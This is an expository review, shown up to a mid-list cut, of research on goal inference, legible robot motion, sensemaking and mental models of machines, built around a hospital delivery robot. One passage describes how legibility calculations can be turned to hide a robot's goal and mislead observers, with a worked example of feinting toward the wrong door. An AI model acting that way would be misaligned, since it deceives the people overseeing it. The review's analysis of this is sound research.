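Infants seem to infer goals before they can talk. In the 1990s, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants an animation of two circles with a rectangle between them. The smaller circle repeatedly jumped over the rectangle to reach the larger one. Once the infants were used to this, the researchers took the rectangle away. The smaller circle then either made the same jump over nothing or went straight to the larger circle. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports that 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump, although the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. Psychologists usually interpret longer looking as a sign of a violated expectation, so the infants apparently expected the circle to take the shortest route available.

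Csibra and Gergely attribute this to a "principle of rational action". An observer accepts a goal as the explanation of an action only if the action seems the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. The jump makes sense only while the rectangle is there.

They also think that infants can reason this way without attributing a mind to the circle. They illustrate this with the riddle about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" adds a desire. They hypothesise that children start with explanations by outcome and add beliefs and desires later, but concede that their experiments can't rule out that infants attribute desires too. If adults can also reason without attributing desires, the nurse could work out the robot's goal without treating the robot as having a mind, which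 would avoid one objection to reason explanations.

The infants might instead have relied on a rule of thumb, such as expecting things to travel in straight lines. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested this with 20 infants. A ball with a face jumped over tall barriers, adjusting its jump to the height of each one. Then a much lower barrier fell in its way, and the ball cleared it with either a new, low jump or one of the high jumps the infants had already seen. Both paths were curved, so a preference for straight lines could not explain a difference in how long the infants looked at them. The infants looked at the needlessly high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4. In a later experiment, infants expected an efficient jump even from an agent that had been inefficient before. *Better Together*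 found a similar difference in 14-month-olds, who looked at the harder of two actions for 10.3 seconds and the easier one for 8.1.

However, looking times are an indirect measure of what infants know. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* raises the possibility that they overstate this knowledge, since simple factors such as an object's novelty can also affect how long infants look.

### Planning in reverse

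Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that will achieve it. An observer starts with the actions and works back to the goal. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way. To calculate it, Baker and colleagues assume that every step costs the agent something until it reaches its goal, and that it usually, but not always, chooses the best next step. The last term is how likely the goal was before the agent did anything.

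In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the alien walked round the end of a solid wall, and participants rated A and B about equally likely because the route suited both. In others, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the alien made the same movements in these mazes, participants rated B much less likely because the alien had not taken the shortcut.

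Participants' ratings correlated at 0.97 with a version of the model in which the alien occasionally changes its goal, but a crude rule that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96. Their predictions differed mainly when the last step fitted both A and B but the earlier path favoured A. In those cases participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the model predicted, whereas the crude rule predicted almost equal ratings.

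A later experiment distinguished them more clearly. After watching an alien make several journeys, 23 people predicted its route from a new starting point. If it had repeatedly passed through the same out-of-the-way spot, they tended to infer that it meant to go there, and predicted that it would do so again. The predictions of a model that allowed for such subgoals correlated with theirs at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the crude rule.

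### Predictable and legible motion

A robot that can estimate what an observer will infer can also choose its movements to influence that inference. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

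Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare this with handwriting in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read their writing. In a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is what a friend who opened it would expect.

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) write that the predictable path maximises P(path | goal) and the legible path maximises P(goal | path). In a corridor with one destination at each end, the same path does both, because walking east makes sense only if the goal is at the east end. The predictable and legible paths differ when an efficient path to one goal is also a fairly efficient start towards another.

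### A robot and two doors

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a hall with two doors in the far wall. Door A leads to the ward and door B to the laboratory. The robot starts at (0, 0), A is at (−2.8, 9.6) and B is at (2.8, 9.6), so both doors are 10 units away. The robot is going to A, but the nurse thinks the two doors are equally likely.

Dragan and Srinivasa estimate the observer's belief with this formula:

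P(G | ξ) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(ξ) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)).

G is a possible goal, S is the starting point, Q is where the robot is now, and ξ is its path from S to Q. C(ξ) is the cost of that path, and V(X, G) is the lowest cost of getting from X to G. The formula compares the cost of reaching G by way of the observed path with the cost of the best path from S. The bigger the detour ξ would be on the way to G, the less likely G is.

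If cost is simply distance, most of the formula cancels out here. The path so far has the same cost whichever door the robot is heading for, and both doors were equally far away at the start. Only the remaining distances matter:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(distance to B − distance to A))).

After 4 units straight towards A, the robot has 6 units left to A and 6.97 to B, so the nurse gives A a probability of about 0.72. If the robot instead spends those 4 units heading for (−2.4, 3.2), further to the left, the probability is about 0.86, and the whole journey is only about 4 per cent longer.

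To compare whole paths, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal, G*, over the journey and give more weight to the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

A simple choice of weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the journey. The weight falls steadily to zero on arrival, when the goal is obvious anyway.

| | Straight to A | By way of (−2.4, 3.2) |
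|---|---|---|
| Distance left to A after 4 units | 6.00 | 6.41 |
| Distance left to B after 4 units | 6.97 | 8.25 |
| Probability of A after 4 units | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Length of the whole path | 10.00 | 10.41 |
| Legibility score at a steady speed | 0.69 | 0.77 |

A robot can find a legible path by starting with the predictable one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise its legibility score. Animators have long exaggerated movements to make a character's intentions clear. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that their robot also exaggerates its movements, although nobody programmed it to.

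### Tests with human observers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the two properties differ. The participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects close together. The movement either went directly to that object or swung away from the other one.

Some participants first imagined the movement they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. On average, they rated the direct movement 0.8 points higher than the legible one. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored more for earlier correct answers and nothing for wrong ones. Their scores averaged 6.75 for the legible movement and 5.73 for the direct one, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, since the type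 of movement accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in each measure.

The direct movement was not more predictable when HERB made it. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and each described a different movement. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. This is a problem for the whole method because the formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, and people may not agree on that for an unfamiliar machine.

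Exaggeration can also go too far. If the robot in the hall first moved 4 units directly sideways, to (−4, 0), the formula would give door A a probability of 0.89, higher than for either path in the table. But the journey would be 37 per cent longer, and a real nurse might well conclude that the robot was not going to either door.

A second experiment, with usable answers from 297 people, tested seven versions of the dot's path, each with a different limit on the cost of the exaggeration. Legibility rose with exaggeration at first, then levelled off. It did not fall significantly even for the most exaggerated path. However, many participants had stopped the video near the beginning, so their answers did not reflect the middle of the path. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path before answering. They were more confident and more often correct with moderate exaggeration than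 with none or the maximum. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the robot increase legibility only while the cost of the path stays below a limit.

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together, which is quite different from guessing a goal from a video. The results suggested that such motion improved performance, made the collaboration more fluent, and increased people's trust and comfort.

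### What the onlooker needs to infer

Newer methods often learn to produce legible motion instead of calculating it from a fixed cost function. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes several, including one that uses diffusion, a technique best known for generating images. But more legible motion does not help much if it reveals something the onlooker has no use for.

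Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor mostly needs to know which side it will pass on, not where it will end up. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 45 people, who walked back and forth along a hallway while a robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot's motion signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination, especially if the robot updated its choice of side as they moved. They also found the robot more competent and the encounters less demanding. In a second study with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted participants walk smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently reflect the benefit.

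A robot's motion can also show what it has inferred about a person's goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in similar directions, the most efficient movement does not show which one the robot has chosen, so the user has to keep steering in case the robot is wrong.

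Liu and colleagues' robot scores each possible movement by how much more typical it is of someone reaching for the inferred object than for the object most easily confused with it. The robot balances this score against progress towards the inferred object. They tested the system with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real arm. Users understood significantly better which object the robot had inferred, and steered with less effort, than with standard assistance that took the most efficient path.

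The order of an agent's steps can be legible too. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) deals with legible plans and notes that actions can communicate a goal when the agent and observer have no other channel. Suppose a robot has to fetch water, which every errand requires, and a medicine that only one patient takes. If it can fetch them in either order, fetching the medicine first lets the staff work out sooner which patient the errand is for. A software agent could similarly start with the file that only its current task requires. But the experiments above all involved movement, so they are weak evidence that people would follow a software agent's work more easily.

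### Meeting expectations and hiding goals

Planning researchers call behaviour "explicable" if it fits what the observer expects of the agent. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, an agent can either conform to people's expectations or change them by explaining, as in model reconciliation. Suppose the short corridor is open but crowded, so the robot would need 6 minutes to get through it, not the 2 minutes the nurse assumes. The long corridor takes 5 minutes. The robot could take the short corridor and lose a minute without puzzling anyone, or it could take the long corridor and explain why. One explanation might cover many later trips, whereas conforming would lose a minute on each. If a bed blocks the short corridor completely, the robot cannot do what the nurse expects.

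The calculations that make a robot's goal obvious can also be used to hide it. If the robot in the hall moved straight up the middle, the nurse would still think A and B equally likely until it turned. If it headed for B for its first 4 units, the nurse would give B a probability of 0.72, and the robot could then turn and reach A by a path only about 10 per cent longer than the direct one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers both legible and deliberately illegible motion, with more than one observer. Hiding a goal is sometimes reasonable. A hospital, for example, might not want visitors to know where a robot is taking controlled drugs. But Sreedharan and colleagues warn that harm can result when people don't realise that an apparently simple tool is modelling their minds.

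An agent can invent a reason more easily than it can invent a journey that people watched it make. But it can still choose its actions to mislead, so observable behaviour is not necessarily a faithful explanation.

### When goal inference fails

Goal inference can also go wrong when nobody intends to mislead, because it assumes that agents act efficiently. Csibra and Gergely note that reasoning from the actual situation fails when someone acts on a false belief or pretends. If an error in the robot's map put the ward behind door B, the nurse would see the robot head for B and infer that it was going to the laboratory. A faulty wheel that pulled the robot to the left could produce the same path as a deliberate attempt to signal door A. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reviews evidence that 7- to 12-month-olds may not see an action as goal-directed at all if it is inefficient.

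Adults can explain a strange path by assuming the agent made a mistake or had an extra errand. But Baker and colleagues point out that an endless number of goals could explain any behaviour, and an observer who adds enough subgoals can fit any path. Their participants had an easier task than the nurse does, because the mazes in the first two experiments had marked goals and the instructions described the dots as intelligent.

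The formula for the two doors likewise works only if the true goal is on the observer's list. If the nurse does not know that there is a charging point in the hall, its prior probability is zero, and no movement by the robot can raise it. The formula would keep dividing the probability between the doors and could assign a high probability to one of them, even though the robot was heading for neither. Unusual goals are therefore hard to detect, although people may have more reason to worry about them than about familiar ones. A longer list causes other difficulties. If it included a third door between A and B, the robot could not exaggerate its path to that door, because swinging to either side would suggest A or B.

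Observers also have to see the behaviour and have time to interpret it. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs in the observer's calculation by a number λ, which is larger for a more distracted person. If λ is 2 in the hall, the probability of door A after 4 units falls from 0.72 to 0.62 on the straight path and from 0.86 to 0.71 on the bent one. As λ grows, both probabilities approach 0.5, where the nurse can learn nothing from the robot's movements. People have much the same difficulty with a software agent that changes fifty files in two seconds or works on a server where nobody is watching. They can read a log afterwards, but by then it is too late to stop the agent from acting.

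Even perfectly legible behaviour explains only part of the detour. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants could infer any one of an action, its goal and its surroundings from the other two. Similarly, a nurse who knows that the robot is going to the ward and sees it in the long corridor can infer that something is probably wrong with the short one. But the robot would move in the same way whether a bed was blocking the short corridor, cleaners had closed it, or the robot had misclassified a shadow on camera as an obstacle, so the nurse still has to ask which it was.

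## How do people make sense of a machine that surprises them?

The nurse probably has some idea of what happened before asking the robot anything. If a bed was in the way last week, the nurse may suspect the same today and interpret the robot's answer with that in mind. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (2006), Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman set out a theory of how people form and give up such ideas. They hoped this "data-frame theory" would be useful for intelligent systems.

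### Data and frames

Sensemaking is the deliberate effort to understand events, usually after a surprise. In one theory of sensemaking, people interpret data through a "frame", which can be a story, map, script or plan. Data bring a frame to mind, and the frame then determines what the person counts as data. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) gives the example of a farmer, a sailor and a meteorologist who watch the same weather but look for different cues and build different pictures from them. According to the theory, then, people do not take in the facts first and interpret them afterwards.

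The first few pieces of data, called "anchors" in the theory, matter a great deal because they call up the initial frame. According to Matuschak's *Klein et al*, a set of notes on a 2007 chapter about the theory, people use three or four anchors at most. People stop trying to make sense of a situation when the frame fits the data and leaves nothing important unexplained, which can happen even when the frame is wrong.

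### The nurse and the lost robot

*FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Institute, divides sensemaking into six activities: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing frames, seeking a new frame, and reframing. Many situations involve only one or two of these, but an afternoon of problems with the robot could involve all six.

The robot arrives by the long corridor, and its screen reads "short corridor blocked". These two facts are the nurse's anchors, and they remind the nurse of a familiar frame, in which a bed is in the way. The nurse elaborates the frame by adding that the delivery will be about three minutes late and that someone should find a porter to move the bed.

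Then a porter walks in from the short corridor and says that it is empty. The nurse did not expect this and questions the frame. Perhaps there never was a bed, or perhaps someone just moved it. The nurse decides that someone moved it, which preserves the frame. When the robot rolls past the desk and stops four metres beyond it, the nurse supposes that the robot is leaving room for a trolley. Sieck and colleagues call such arguments "knowledge shields" because they protect a frame from contrary evidence.

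The robot stays where it is, and the nurse begins to compare frames. Maybe someone has redirected the robot to the next ward, but the label on the drawer names the nurse's own ward. Neither frame explains why the robot stopped where it did, so the nurse needs more data to find a new one. Experienced people often get it by acting on the situation and watching what happens, which Phillips and Battaglia (2003) call "shaking the tree" in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*. The nurse sends the robot to the linen room, and it stops four metres past that as well.

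The nurse takes the two stops as new anchors and reframes the problem as an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The "obstacle" in the short corridor was a wall that, by the robot's estimate, was still four metres further on. The nurse ignored a scrape on a door frame that morning but now treats it as evidence. The nurse's goal also changes from getting a corridor cleared to stopping the robot and finding out where it left the morning's medicines.

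People are often right to preserve a frame, since porters do move beds and contrary evidence can be mistaken, but it is hard for them to tell when preserving it has become a mistake. Phillips and Battaglia describe Joe, a trainee pilot flying alone over Ohio. The first town looked larger than on the map, but Joe assumed it had grown. A runway pointed 20 or 30 degrees away from where it should have, and that did not bother him either. Even when another runway was more than 45 degrees off, he was not sure he was lost, because his instruments showed him on course. He accepted that he was lost only at the Ohio River, 30 to 40 miles east of his route. One of the instruments, a gyroscope, was off by about 20 degrees and, like the robot's screen, had kept supplying evidence for the wrong frame.

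### Three years of experiments

The theory grew out of a project for the US Army that ran from 2001 to 2004. In the first year, the researchers studied six experts and six novices in information operations, whose job is to influence how people in a conflict zone think and decide. The participants read scenarios based on real incidents from peacekeeping in Bosnia, each made up of 11 to 17 situation reports, and said what they thought was going on as they read. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, which refugees then carried to a second camp. The researchers mixed in irrelevant messages to make the pattern harder to see.

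Experts and novices used the same reasoning strategies, such as inferring a cause from its effect, although the experts had been expected to use more complex reasoning. The experts made more connections because they knew more. They were also more likely to question the quality of the data, whereas novices tended to accept reports without question and sometimes treated important ones as noise.

The researchers also collected 14 accounts of getting lost while driving, which helped them describe how frames go wrong and how people recover. The accounts came from volunteers at the researchers' own company, so they are more useful for generating hypotheses than for testing the theory.

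In the third year, Sieck and colleagues looked for differences between experts and novices in three experiments. For the first, coders who did not know the hypotheses sorted remarks from the first year's sessions, using data from 11 people, five of them experts. Questioning accounted for 32 per cent of the experts' remarks about making sense of the situation and 37 per cent of the novices', but the difference was not significant. Experts were more inclined to finish making sense of the situation before proposing what to do. Sieck and colleagues call this the most striking difference, but it was not significant either (p = 0.101).

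The other two experiments involved the same 60 people: 20 with no military background, 23 trained novices and 17 with field experience. In one, participants read about an Afghan governor who seemed to support the American side but had met its adversaries. In the real incident, he was trying to improve relations between local groups. Among those with field experience, 77 per cent questioned the evidence against him, compared with 65 per cent of the trained novices and 45 per cent of the laypeople. The difference between the field group and the laypeople narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). People with military training were also more likely to say they should suspend judgement, but the two coders who classified the answers on this point initially agreed on only 56 per cent of them.

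The last experiment concerned Serb students in Kosovo who rode to college on a bus with a military escort. When the Americans reduced the escort, the number of passengers fell from 60 or more a day to 10. The Americans had tried to convince the students that the bus was still safe, but the students' mothers were deciding whether they could ride. Only three of the 60 participants guessed this. Field experience made no difference to whether they guessed it, but it did affect whether they asked two questions that could have led them to the answer.

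| Question | Laypeople (20) | Trained novices (23) | Field experience (13) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the students stop riding? | 10% | 4% | 23% | 50% |
| Is someone else influencing their decision? | 5% | 9% | 23% | 50% |

Sieck, Peluso and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Questioning Strategies for Making Sense of a Surprise*, point out that neither question needs technical sophistication. This is encouraging for the nurse, who could ask equally simple questions about the robot. But the percentages represent few people. Five of the 17 people with field experience asked each question, as did three of the other 43. If one of those five had not asked it, the difference between the groups would no longer have been statistically significant.

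The studies are good evidence that people do the things the theory describes, at least when researchers ask them to think aloud. They are much weaker evidence that experts and novices use the same strategies, because a study of 11 people could detect only large differences. They also hardly test the division into six activities. In the first experiment, the coders could separate only elaborating, questioning and comparing, and they placed no remarks in the category for noticing an anomaly.

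### Weick and Sensible AI

Klein's theory describes how a person thinks, whereas the organisational theorist Karl Weick paid more attention to the person's surroundings. His 1995 book *Sensemaking in Organizations*, which brought the subject to prominence, describes people as alternating between particulars and explanations, much as they move between data and frames in Klein's theory. But Weick also held that people's explanations depend on who they think they are and whom they expect to judge their conclusions. In his view, people need a plausible story that lets them get on with what they are doing more than they need an accurate one.

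*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) turns Weick's seven properties of sensemaking into claims about how people understand explanations from machine-learning systems.

| Property | Claim about machine explanation |
|---|---|
| Identity | Given several explanations, people take in the ones that support a positive view of themselves. |
| Social context | An explanation's effectiveness depends on the social setting. |
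| Retrospection | Giving an explanation before people have had time to reflect makes sensemaking worse. |
| Enactment (people help to create the situation they interpret) | The order in which people see explanations affects what they understand. |
| Ongoing activity | An interruption can change what people understand, through the emotion it causes. |
| Extracted cues | Highlighting different parts of an explanation leads to different understandings. |
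| Plausibility over accuracy | People who have plausible explanations are not inclined to look for the accurate one. |

To illustrate the last claim, Kaur and colleagues imagine a radiologist using software that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A coloured map shows which parts of the image the software relied on. Some are in the lungs, which seems plausible, but others are near the edges and reflect how the X-ray was taken. The radiologist might decide that the patient had coughed and moved. This would be a knowledge shield in Klein's sense, hiding a serious flaw in the software. Published research has reported this flaw, but the radiologist is fictional, and Kaur and colleagues did not test any of the seven claims.

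Kaur and colleagues take their design ideas from organisations such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which have avoided catastrophes despite high risks. For instance, a system could show a doctor cases with similar inputs but different diagnoses, or ask whether its own explanation makes sense. It could also have several members of a team judge a case separately. According to Weick, though, people who face too many possible interpretations need clearer priorities rather than more information. Kaur and colleagues recognise the danger of overloading users, but several of their ideas would still give users more to read.

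*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) draws a different lesson from Weick, that an explanation's value lies partly in how well it guides action. This seems right but incomplete. "Short corridor blocked" was all the nurse needed to know when a bed really was in the way. But when the robot was lost, the same plausible message led the nurse to look for a porter while medicines may have been going to the wrong places.

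### Explaining to someone with the wrong frame

If surprise triggers sensemaking, a machine should explain itself when it does something its user did not expect. But it can't wait for the user to look puzzled, because a user with the wrong frame may see nothing puzzling, like the nurse who had seen detours before.

The robot's message on the bad afternoon also passes most of the tests in the theories so far. It was faithful, since the robot had turned because it detected what it classed as an obstacle. It was brief and answered the contrastive question. But it made the nurse more confident in the wrong frame, because a blocked corridor fit the nurse's suspicion that a bed was in the way.

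The robot could have helped more by reporting what did not fit, for example that two doorways were not where its map placed them. Such a report would give the nurse a reason to question the frame, whereas a justification would give reasons to accept the detour. The robot would not need to detect that it was lost, only to record and display the mismatch, even if its planner had classed it as unimportant.

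However, people can also explain away contrary evidence from a machine. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) discuss Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched off. In their account, the pilot at the controls climbed steeply, apparently unaware that the plane could stall once the autopilot was off. A stall warning sounded, then stopped because the plane had become too slow for the warning system to work. The pilot probably took the silence as a good sign. When a colleague correctly lowered the nose, the plane sped up and the warning came back, which made the right action look like a mistake.

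Other accounts put more weight on the pilot's training. Either way, the crew had plenty of evidence against their frame but no other frame that made sense of it. Klein and colleagues suggest that anomalies become harder to explain away as they accumulate, until people lose faith in their story. If this happened on flight 447, it happened too late to prevent the crash. Klein and colleagues base their suggestion on 23 published cases, which Klein alone read and interpreted.

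So a machine should probably offer an alternative frame along with the contrary evidence. The robot could add that it may have lost track of its position. But an alternative frame doesn't guarantee that people will reach the right explanation. In 1988, the captain of the American warship USS Vincennes considered whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane about to attack. According to Klein and colleagues, he rejected the airliner story because it required more explaining away. The ship shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian airliner.

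A machine also cannot simply give its user the right frame. Sieck and colleagues argue that software for intelligence analysts can change the data but cannot transmit understanding, because analysts interpret even a finished chart through their own frames. *GFGE* (2026) similarly notes that the recipient of an explanation may interpret it differently than the analyst intended. A nurse who is sure about the bed might read "position uncertain" as a sign that the bed had confused the robot.

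One way round this is to have users produce the alternative themselves. Phillips and Battaglia describe a training technique in which a trainee interprets a situation, learns that a crystal ball has shown the interpretation to be wrong, and has to find another that fits the same data. A robot could ask the nurse what else might explain the detour, but asking on every trip would be irritating, and it would work only if the nurse knew that robots can lose track of their position.

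General advice to keep an open mind may not make up for missing knowledge of this kind. Phillips and Battaglia report a study in which ten Marine lieutenants practised leading simulated ambushes. The lieutenants did significantly better on test scenarios when they had practised the same type of problem on different terrain. But in the pilot study, practising with one kind of trap did not help trainees anticipate the next. On this evidence, teaching the nurse two or three specific ways the robot goes wrong would be more useful than recommending general vigilance.

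### Tests with automation and AI

Researchers have applied these ideas to automation mainly in aviation. Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 airline pilots and analysed 48 cases in which something in the cockpit surprised them. The pilots had trouble reframing when the cues were subtle, when they were unsure what the automation was doing, and when they had several tasks and little time. Rankin and colleagues treat the pilots' memories as approximate and draw no statistical conclusions from them. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) uses a field survey to compare two explanations of such surprises. The data fitted a sensemaking model well, though in that model understanding is spread across people and machines rather than held by one person.

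In *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, Mohrmann and Field (2026) gave pilots training meant to improve their sensemaking, and it made them better at planning for what might go wrong. Several behaviours, such as spending more time on managing uncertainty, were associated with better performance, but none of these associations remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

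With AI, there is more design than testing. Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, criticise systems that recommend one answer and justify it, because this commits them to a single frame and leaves a user who disagrees to resolve the conflict alone. They turn the data-frame theory into a procedure, with evidence for data and hypotheses for frames. At each step t, the procedure does the following:

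- It extracts evidence Eₜ from the raw information.
- It retrieves a set of hypotheses Hₜ that might explain the evidence.
- It gives each hypothesis H a score s(Eₜ, H) between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the evidence.
- It accepts the best hypothesis if its score reaches a threshold δ. Otherwise, it looks for more evidence, more hypotheses or both.

Suppose δ is 0.7. On the nurse's first two pieces of evidence, the bed hypothesis might score 0.9, so the search would end. After the porter's report and the stop beyond the desk, the score might fall to 0.4, and the search would start again. Like the nurse, the procedure does not look for alternatives while a wrong hypothesis scores well. It also leaves out half of the theory. The theory's central claim is that a frame determines what counts as data, but the formula for extracting evidence does not depend on the current hypotheses.

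The prototype, which helps doctors diagnose skin cancer, lets them make up for some of this. The system lists the visual features it finds in a picture of the skin and suggests possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. A doctor can correct a feature, mark a suspicious area or add a diagnosis, and the system updates its suggestions. In one example, melanoma appears as a possibility only after the user corrects the evidence. Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists.

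According to *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (2026), when AI systems interpret evidence themselves, their contributions can make it hard to see how a team reached an interpretation and how closely any person checked it. A nurse who gets the bed theory from a chatbot's shift summary may not know which facts it is based on, and so may not know what would count against it.

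Few studies have directly tested the data-frame theory's implications for AI explanation. Researchers could do so by leading people into a wrong frame, as the bed did with the nurse, then showing some of them a justification of what the system did and others the evidence that does not fit the frame. They could then measure how long each group took to reframe, and how often the contrary evidence led people to abandon a correct frame.

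## What is a mental model of a machine, and how is a wrong one repaired?

A nurse who has seen the robot lose track of its position will probably suspect the same fault the next time it stops somewhere odd. The nurse used a frame to make sense of the first afternoon, but also learned something about the robot that applies on other days. That knowledge becomes part of the nurse's mental model, or internal account, of how the robot works.

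### From Craik to Rouse and Morris

Researchers have used the term "mental model" in different senses. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and use it to simulate actions before taking them. For example, a nurse who wants the robot to fetch a long box can picture it coming back with the box across its tray and getting stuck in the doorway.

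*Mental Models* (1983), by Philip Johnson-Laird, treats a mental model as a structure for reasoning. In his theory, people imagine the possibilities that a statement allows and look for what is true in all of them. They go wrong when they leave some out. Suppose a nurse knows that a robot takes the long corridor if a bed blocks the short one. When the robot arrives by the long corridor, the nurse concludes that a bed is blocking the short one. This does not follow, because the robot might have taken the long corridor for another reason, but the nurse has imagined only the possibility in which a bed caused the detour.

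In 1983, Donald Norman used "mental model" to mean a user's own theory of a device. He described how people used calculators and other machines, and distinguished their theories from the accurate account that a designer or teacher would give. The users' theories were incomplete, unstable and sometimes superstitious. Some people pressed a calculator's "clear" key several times when once was enough.

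Three years later, William Rouse and Nancy Morris defined a mental model as whatever lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict what it will do next. Mueller and colleagues add that a good model includes the system's limits. Researchers can test for all of these abilities, but the definition doesn't specify what form the knowledge takes, so a few rules of thumb could count as a mental model, as could a detailed simulation.

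### Fragments

Rules of thumb may be most of what people have. Sieck and colleagues concluded from their work with army officers that nobody can realistically build a complete mental model of a complex, open system. Most people, including most experts, rely on fragments, such as local links between cause and effect and familiar patterns of cues. They put these together when they need them. The nurse might know that the robot avoids beds, that it is slow near the lifts and that it once got lost. If asked how the robot chooses a route, the nurse would have to build an answer from these pieces.

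The parts of a mental model can contradict each other. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, gives the example of a child who is sure that all birds fly, that a penguin is a bird and that penguins cannot fly. Adults hold contradictory beliefs too, and scientists' models also have gaps. Keil argues that people manage despite this because they have a good sense of who knows what. The nurse doesn't have to understand how the robot estimates its position, as long as the nurse can tell when a problem needs the technician rather than the porter.

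People also overestimate how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their first experiment, 16 students at Yale learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the design, participants then did the following:

1. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
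2. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
3. They answered a question about each of the four that required an understanding of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding of the four again.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge less in later versions of the experiment, which asked about facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta.

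One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "how does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The nurse can call the robot, load it and open its drawers, and could easily mistake this for knowing how it plans a route. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, discuss the related possibility that people misread the first rating question. If so, ratings fall partly because people come to understand the question better.

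Trying to explain how a zip works can lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things, which goes beyond the usual account that it shows them the gaps in their knowledge of zips. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for all six, including the five they had not explained. Rating something twice can itself lower the second rating, so the next two experiments added a group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Explaining still lowered people's ratings of things they had not explained. For example, people who had tried to explain a zip reported knowing less about how snow forms.

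Asking users to explain a machine may not show them which part of their mental model is wrong. A nurse asked to do this, for example, may become less confident about everything, including the parts they had right.

### Repairing a false belief

Suppose the robot keeps a corridor marked as blocked for an hour after detecting an obstacle, unless someone clears the entry on its screen. The nurse thinks it checks the corridor on every trip. The mistake is natural because, as Mueller and colleagues note, users imagine themselves doing the system's work, and a person in the robot's place would check. At two o'clock the robot detects a bed and takes the long corridor. A porter moves the bed, but at half past two the robot takes the long corridor again, and its screen still shows "short corridor blocked". The nurse assumes someone has left another bed there.

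To repair the nurse's model, the robot or a technician would have to take four steps:

1. **Detect a mismatch.** The nurse expected the robot to come by the short corridor at half past two. The technician can find this out by asking for a prediction, without waiting for the nurse to complain.
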